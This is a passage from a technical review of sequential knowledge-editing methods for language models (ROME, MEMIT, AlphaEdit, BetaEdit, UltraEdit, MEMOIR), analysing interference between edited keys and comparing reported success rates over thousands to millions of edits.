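If the keys are the feature directions, the best linear readout for $k_e$ is $C^{-1}k_e$ divided by the key's leverage, and applying it to $k_j$ gives exactly the coefficient $p$. ROME in effect builds the best linear detector for the edited key and scales the whole change in value by the detector's output. The Welch bound, which Borobia and colleagues extended to separate readout vectors, therefore applies to $p$ when $C$ comes from more than $d$ keys, where $d$ is the width of a key. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, $d$ is 16,384, so the root-mean-square $p$ for 100,000 keys is at least 0.007.

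In practice, nobody has a list of a model's keys, so editors estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text. The detector still has a gain of one, so the lower bound still holds for any set of more than $d$ keys. But the detector is no longer the best one for the facts being edited, and the interference between them can be far above the minimum. The bound doesn't limit interference among only a few hundred facts. With 128 linearly independent keys, an editor could build $C$ from those keys alone (using a pseudoinverse) and get $p=0$ for every pair, but this would ignore everything else stored in the model.

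The Wikipedia estimate can be used to calculate how much an edit disturbs ordinary text. If $\bar C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over the tokens, the mean squared $p$ between an edited key $k_e$ and a random token is $1/(k_e^\top\bar C^{-1}k_e)$. The denominator averages $d$ over the keys in the text, so an edit at a typical key shifts the output on a typical token by about $1/\sqrt d$ of the edit's size, or 0.8% in GPT-J. If the signs of the shifts are random, a hundred such edits shift the output by 8% of the size of one edit, and a thousand shift it by 25%.

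### Overlap between real facts

Hu and colleagues measured $p$ in eleven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families and GPT-J, for every ordered pair of 128 facts that all the models could complete correctly. Every layer of every model had some overlap. Most values were close to zero, but the distributions had heavy tails, with a few pairs overlapping strongly.

They also report that overlap weakens as models grow. Heat maps of the first layer do look cleaner in larger models, as one would expect from the wider keys alone. Their formal measure of the trend, kurtosis, is less convincing. Kurtosis describes how heavy a distribution's tails are relative to its overall spread, so halving every $p$ would halve the interference but leave the kurtosis unchanged. Higher kurtosis therefore doesn't by itself mean less overlap.

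Among the strongest overlaps, "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" had a first-layer $p$ of 0.87 to 0.98 in the GPT-2 models and 1.00 in GPT-J. At $p=1$, an edit that changes Mayakovsky's native language to French also changes Bukovsky's. Hu and colleagues attribute such cases to related knowledge, since both men were native Russian speakers. But "Mac OS X 10.1" and "Windows 8.1" also scored 1.00 in GPT-J, as did "Pierre Trabaud" and "Patrick Rambaud".

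The two names in each of these pairs end in the same token. ROME takes the key from the subject's last token, and the input to GPT-J's first MLP there depends only on that token, because GPT-J runs attention alongside the MLP and adds no position information to the token's embedding. Two names that end in the same token must then have the same key, whatever they refer to. This would also explain why GPT-J has seven pairs at 1.00 and nothing else above 0.13. The next-highest pair is "Windows 2000" and "Honda S2000". More dimensions would not separate the names in the seven pairs, because their keys at that layer are identical.

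### Whether superposition is why repeated editing fails

Hu and colleagues report that ROME and its successor MEMIT ruin a model after dozens or hundreds of consecutive edits, and they call superposition the fundamental reason. The interference would vanish if every $p$ were zero, but $p$ is nonzero everywhere in real models. In their one editing experiment, repeated ROME edits to GPT-J steadily lowered its confidence in unrelated facts until it lost them.

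The algebra correctly shows that this formula cannot edit without side effects, but it doesn't explain why models fail so early. Hu and colleagues say that interference accumulates linearly, but they also find that $p$ averages about zero, and the sum of contributions with random signs grows like $\sqrt n$. By the estimate above, a few hundred edits would shift ordinary outputs by 10–20% of one edit. That could still be serious if the edits are much larger than the values they replace, but then the size of the edits is as much a cause as the overlap. The experiment also didn't vary the amount of superposition.

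Later work has changed the editing procedure while keeping the model, and therefore its geometry, fixed. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, made the same 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, one at a time, with and without adding the keys of past edits to the covariance matrix. Without those keys, none of the edits worked by the end, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen to 10. With them, 95.6% of edits worked and the MMLU score was 59.8. The failed run used an outdated covariance estimate, which covered the keys in Wikipedia text but not those of the facts already edited.

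Liu and colleagues trace the damage to the total change in the weights, which grew sharply in the runs without history. They prove that including past keys keeps this total smaller, assuming no two edits pull in opposing directions. Each new edit then avoids the directions that earlier edits used, so overlapping changes stop accumulating. Making edits smaller by doubling the penalty on changes to existing knowledge, or by using the keys of random subjects in place of past ones, also slowed the growth but made the edits less successful.

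One of their tests does support the view that overlap between keys makes edits fail. They moved the edit from the subject's last token to the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", which gives many facts nearly the same key. After 300 of these edits to Llama 3, only 54.7% worked, even with past keys included, and by 2,000 the model was useless. This kind of editor fails when keys nearly coincide, but it can handle the small overlaps between most pairs of facts, at least for a few thousand edits.

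The order of training also affects how many edited facts a model retains. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, point out that editing studies usually fine-tune on each fact until the model has learned it, then don't return to it. They compared this with ordinary training, which cycles through all the facts repeatedly. For 1,000 facts in Llama 3 8B, cycling raised one fine-tuning method's success rate from 75.3% to 99.7% and another's from 3.8% to 90.5%. Training on one fact at a time had caused later facts to overwrite earlier ones, even though the same weights could hold nearly all of them.

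### Protecting old facts with a projection

MEMIT, also from Meng and colleagues in 2022, writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. For new keys $K_1$ and the errors $R=V_1-WK_1$ in their current values, the update to one matrix is

$$\Delta=RK_1^\top\big(K_0K_0^\top+K_1K_1^\top\big)^{-1},$$

where $K_0$ holds the keys to preserve. This is the same kind of least-squares compromise that UCE uses to remove concepts from image generators.

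*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid the compromise. It takes the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as $K_0$ and lets $P$ be the projection onto their null space, the directions perpendicular to all of them. An update of the form $\Delta P$ has no effect on any preserved key, because $PK_0=0$. Within that restriction, AlphaEdit fits the new facts while penalizing large updates and changes to earlier edits.

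The table shows the results of 2,000 edits in batches of 100. An edit counts as a success if the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one, so a ruined model that guesses at random scores about 50%. The neighbouring facts are facts about similar subjects that the edit should not change.

| Model | Method | Successful edits | Neighbouring facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
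| Llama 3 8B | None | 7.9% | 89.5% |
| | ROME | 64.4% | 49.4% |
| | MEMIT | 65.7% | 51.6% |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 67.9% |
| GPT-J | None | 16.2% | 83.1% |
| | ROME | 57.5% | 52.1% |
| | MEMIT | 98.6% | 63.6% |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 75.5% |

AlphaEdit did best on both counts, and Fang and colleagues found the model's general abilities intact after 3,000 edits. But Llama 3 still lost 22 points on neighbouring facts, so AlphaEdit did not leave old knowledge unchanged.

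The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, as *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes. It also requires a null space, and 100,000 keys usually leave none. Keys in Llama 3 8B have 14,336 entries, and Liu and colleagues point out that $K_0K_0^\top$ typically has full rank, so only the zero vector is perpendicular to every preserved key. AlphaEdit therefore treats eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero, which lets it edit along directions that existing knowledge uses little. MEMIT also favors these directions, but it weights all directions smoothly by how little existing keys use them, while AlphaEdit excludes those above the cut-off and treats the rest alike.

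Even the sampled facts therefore change slightly. If $\tau$ is the cut-off, the squared changes to all the preserved values add up to at most

$$\lVert\Delta PK_0\rVert^2\le\tau\,\lVert\Delta P\rVert^2.$$

The limit on the leak grows with the square of the total weight change, so the leak is small for a small update, but rapid weight growth can undo the protection. Liu and colleagues measured a leak that grew over the course of 2,000 single edits to Llama 3 and was often larger than MEMIT's.

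The room for exact edits also shrinks as edits accumulate. *EvoEdit* (2025) notes that the list of keys to protect keeps growing, so an editor has to keep re-estimating the null space. As with a fixed linear eraser, exact changes and exact protection share the same $d$ dimensions, and protecting each new fact with an independent key uses one more. In one matrix of Llama 3 8B, protecting 10,000 such facts exactly would use 10,000 of the 14,336 dimensions, not counting those needed to protect what the model learned in training.

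Liu and colleagues' BetaEdit puts the penalty on changes to old knowledge back into AlphaEdit's formula. It also recalculates the projection every 1,000 edits to cover the facts written so far. Without this recalculation, success fell to nearly zero within 5,000 edits on Llama 3.

### Where the methods break down

Liu and colleagues then compared methods over longer runs, making one edit at a time. They also gave MEMIT and AlphaEdit the keys of past edits. They counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top choice, which is a stricter standard than the one in the previous table and means that a ruined model scores 0%.

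| Model | Method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 99.3% | 87.1% | 0.0% |
| | AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | BetaEdit | 96.8% | 89.0% | 73.2% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 97.8% | 74.5% | 27.2% |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 95.9% | 82.6% |
| | BetaEdit | 98.8% | 96.6% | 86.0% |

With its projection, AlphaEdit did worse than MEMIT in one model and better in the other. MEMIT also kept working through 10,000 edits once Liu and colleagues added BetaEdit's refreshed projection to it. But after 10,000 BetaEdit edits, the share of neighbouring facts that Llama 3 answered correctly had fallen from 21.8% to 10.2%.

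Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated AlphaEdit's experiments with batches of 100 and confirmed its main scores at 2,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested scored 48–49%, no better than guessing, but at 10,000, GPT-J scored 97.8% and Llama 3 8B scored 69.4%. It would be strange for a real collapse to hit four different models equally and then reverse, and Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit worked well on GPT-J at 5,000 edits. An evaluation error seems more likely for GPT-J, and Suresh and Hariharan leave that possibility open.

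Their evidence of wider damage is clearer. On Llama 3 8B, the MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over 10,000 edits. Edited models generated incoherent text after only 2,000 edits despite excellent probability scores, and they could not tell whether the editing or the released code was responsible. AlphaEdit also failed at 2,000 edits on Gemma 2 2B, but they think this failure is unrelated and happened because Gemma rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the activation, which the formula doesn't allow for.

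Batch size also seems to matter. AlphaEdit, applied in batches of 100, scored 74–86% on Llama 3 after 20,000 edits from ZsRE, a collection of factual questions. When Liu and colleagues made one edit at a time, they recorded 0% after 10,000 edits from the same collection. A model does not reach its capacity at a fixed number of edits.

### From thousands to millions

*UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reached two million edits. For each fact, the method records the input $h$ to an editable matrix and the gradient of the loss with respect to that matrix's output, which indicates how the output should change. It subtracts a running average from the gradient and divides each entry by a running standard deviation, both taken over all the edits so far. A least-squares formula then turns each batch of inputs and desired changes into a single update. The method keeps no list of past facts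 and adds no memory to the model.

*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses this running normalisation and refines it in a method called StableEdit. StableEdit makes some practice edits to get good initial averages and removes correlations between the entries of the gradient. The table gives scores for Llama 3 8B on UltraEditBench, a set of questions that Gu and colleagues built from Wikidata.

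| Method | Edits | Edited questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27.3% | 27.2% |
| MEMIT | 20,000 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 20,000 | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| UltraEdit | 20,000 | 85.7% | 68.7% |
| StableEdit | 20,000 | 88.9% | 69.1% |
| UltraEdit | 2,000,000 | 83.5% | 78.1% |

The two million facts outnumber the dimensions of a key in this model by about 140 to 1, so the edits cannot all be exact and independent. They don't have to be, because an edit works as long as the model ranks the right answer highest. On another collection, WikiBigEdit, the same model scored 69.0% after 500,000 edits with UltraEdit and 72.4% with StableEdit.

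The right-hand column is a poor measure of preservation. Scores on unrelated questions rose from 27% to 78%, so the edits must have taught the model something that helps outside the edited set, perhaps the usual form of the answers. This could also explain some of the gain on edited questions. The large gain on unrelated questions could hide a loss of older knowledge.

Gu and colleagues found almost no change on four general benchmarks after 20,000 edits, and Ma and colleagues found stable results on five language tasks after up to 30,000. Gu and colleagues did not run such tests after two million edits, so the evidence that a model can absorb millions of facts is much better than the evidence that it keeps its general abilities afterward.

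Without normalisation, UltraEdit's edits were too weak to have any effect, though both groups report that performance collapses. UltraEdit scored 36.15% on ZsRE, averaged over three models, which is the same as the average for those models before any editing. A better test froze the running averages early on and kept editing. The stale statistics then caused success to fall from 84.5% to 1.1% and the score on unrelated questions to fall from 41.3% to 0.1%.

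The analysis by Ma and colleagues suggests why normalisation reduces interference between edits. The interference on a fact is a sum of terms $p\,\delta_i$, and normalisation acts on $\delta_i$, the change in value. Subtracting the average gradient removes the part of the change that all edits share. The remaining changes vary in direction from edit to edit, so their contributions largely cancel even where keys overlap. Gu and colleagues instead argue that normalisation has the same effect as the whitening of keys in MEMIT. That can't be quite right, because rescaling each entry separately doesn't remove the correlations between entries, and the update formula uses the original inputs anyway.

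Their measurements fit this account. On GPT-J, consecutive updates from UltraEdit and StableEdit were nearly perpendicular. On Llama 3, the size of their updates stayed bounded, while the size of AlphaEdit's grew steadily. Perpendicular updates keep the total weight change from growing in proportion to the number of edits, but they don't rule out interference, since two edits with the same key can still have perpendicular changes in value.

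Ma and colleagues also found that later edits worked better when the editor had already made the earlier ones. If each edit simply used up capacity, the earlier ones should have made the later ones harder. They attribute the improvement to running averages, which get better with more edits. Their supporting proof assumes that the gradients' statistics drift more and more slowly, an assumption they could check only indirectly.

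### Shared weights or added memory

Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and store edits in an added component. GRACE keeps an entry for each edit in a codebook, and WISE trains a side memory. *MEMOIR* (2025) adds a memory matrix and writes each edit to a small part of it, chosen according to the input. It reports the following scores on Llama 3 after 15,000 edits from ZsRE.

| Method | Edited questions | Reworded questions | Unrelated questions |
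|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| GRACE | 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.43 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

All three preserved unrelated answers almost perfectly, which no method that rewrites shared weights has matched at this scale. An editor that responds only to an almost exact match causes no interference, but it misses most of the inputs it should change. GRACE, for example, recalled nearly every edited fact when asked in the original words but only 28% when the question was reworded.

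The largest edit counts nevertheless come from methods that change shared weights. UltraEdit and StableEdit, with 500,000 edits or more, write into the model's existing matrices without routing anything around them. Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning method also does this, and they report 100,000 edits with general abilities preserved. Their method requires keeping the list of facts, because it retrains on the accumulated list as new ones arrive.
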